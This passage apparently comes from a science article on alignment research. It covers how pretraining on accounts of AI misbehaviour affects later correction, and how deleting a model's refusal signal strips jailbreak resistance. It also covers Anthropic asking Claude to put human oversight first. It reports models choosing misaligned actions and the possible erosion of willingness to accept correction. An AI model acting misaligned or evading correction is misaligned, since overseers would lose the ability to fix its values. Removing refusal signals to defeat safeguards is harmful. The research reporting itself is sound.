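Tice's results suggest the opposite. The team also trained models on documents about AI systems behaving badly. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model trained on these documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a model with no added documents and about 45 per cent for models that received them late. Bad examples were easier to correct when they came early, even though the early model received eleven times as much of this material. One possible reason is that long exposure to misconduct gives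 a model a more distinct representation of it, and so gives fine-tuning a clearer target. But these documents described other systems' misconduct, and bad principles stated in the model's own voice might be harder to remove.

Clear internal separation also has a drawback. In Bruijns's networks, it allowed fine-tuning to suppress one task and spare the other. That would help a developer correct a mistaken value, but an attacker could exploit it too. The models with notes lost the most jailbreak resistance when Minder's team deleted the refusal signal, and the researchers suggest that a clearer internal representation of harm may be easier to find and cancel.

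In its January document, Anthropic asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its own wider ethical judgement for now, because flawed training might have left it with mistaken values that it can't detect. This willingness to accept correction also comes from training, and reinforcement learning that rewards only finished tasks could wear it away too.
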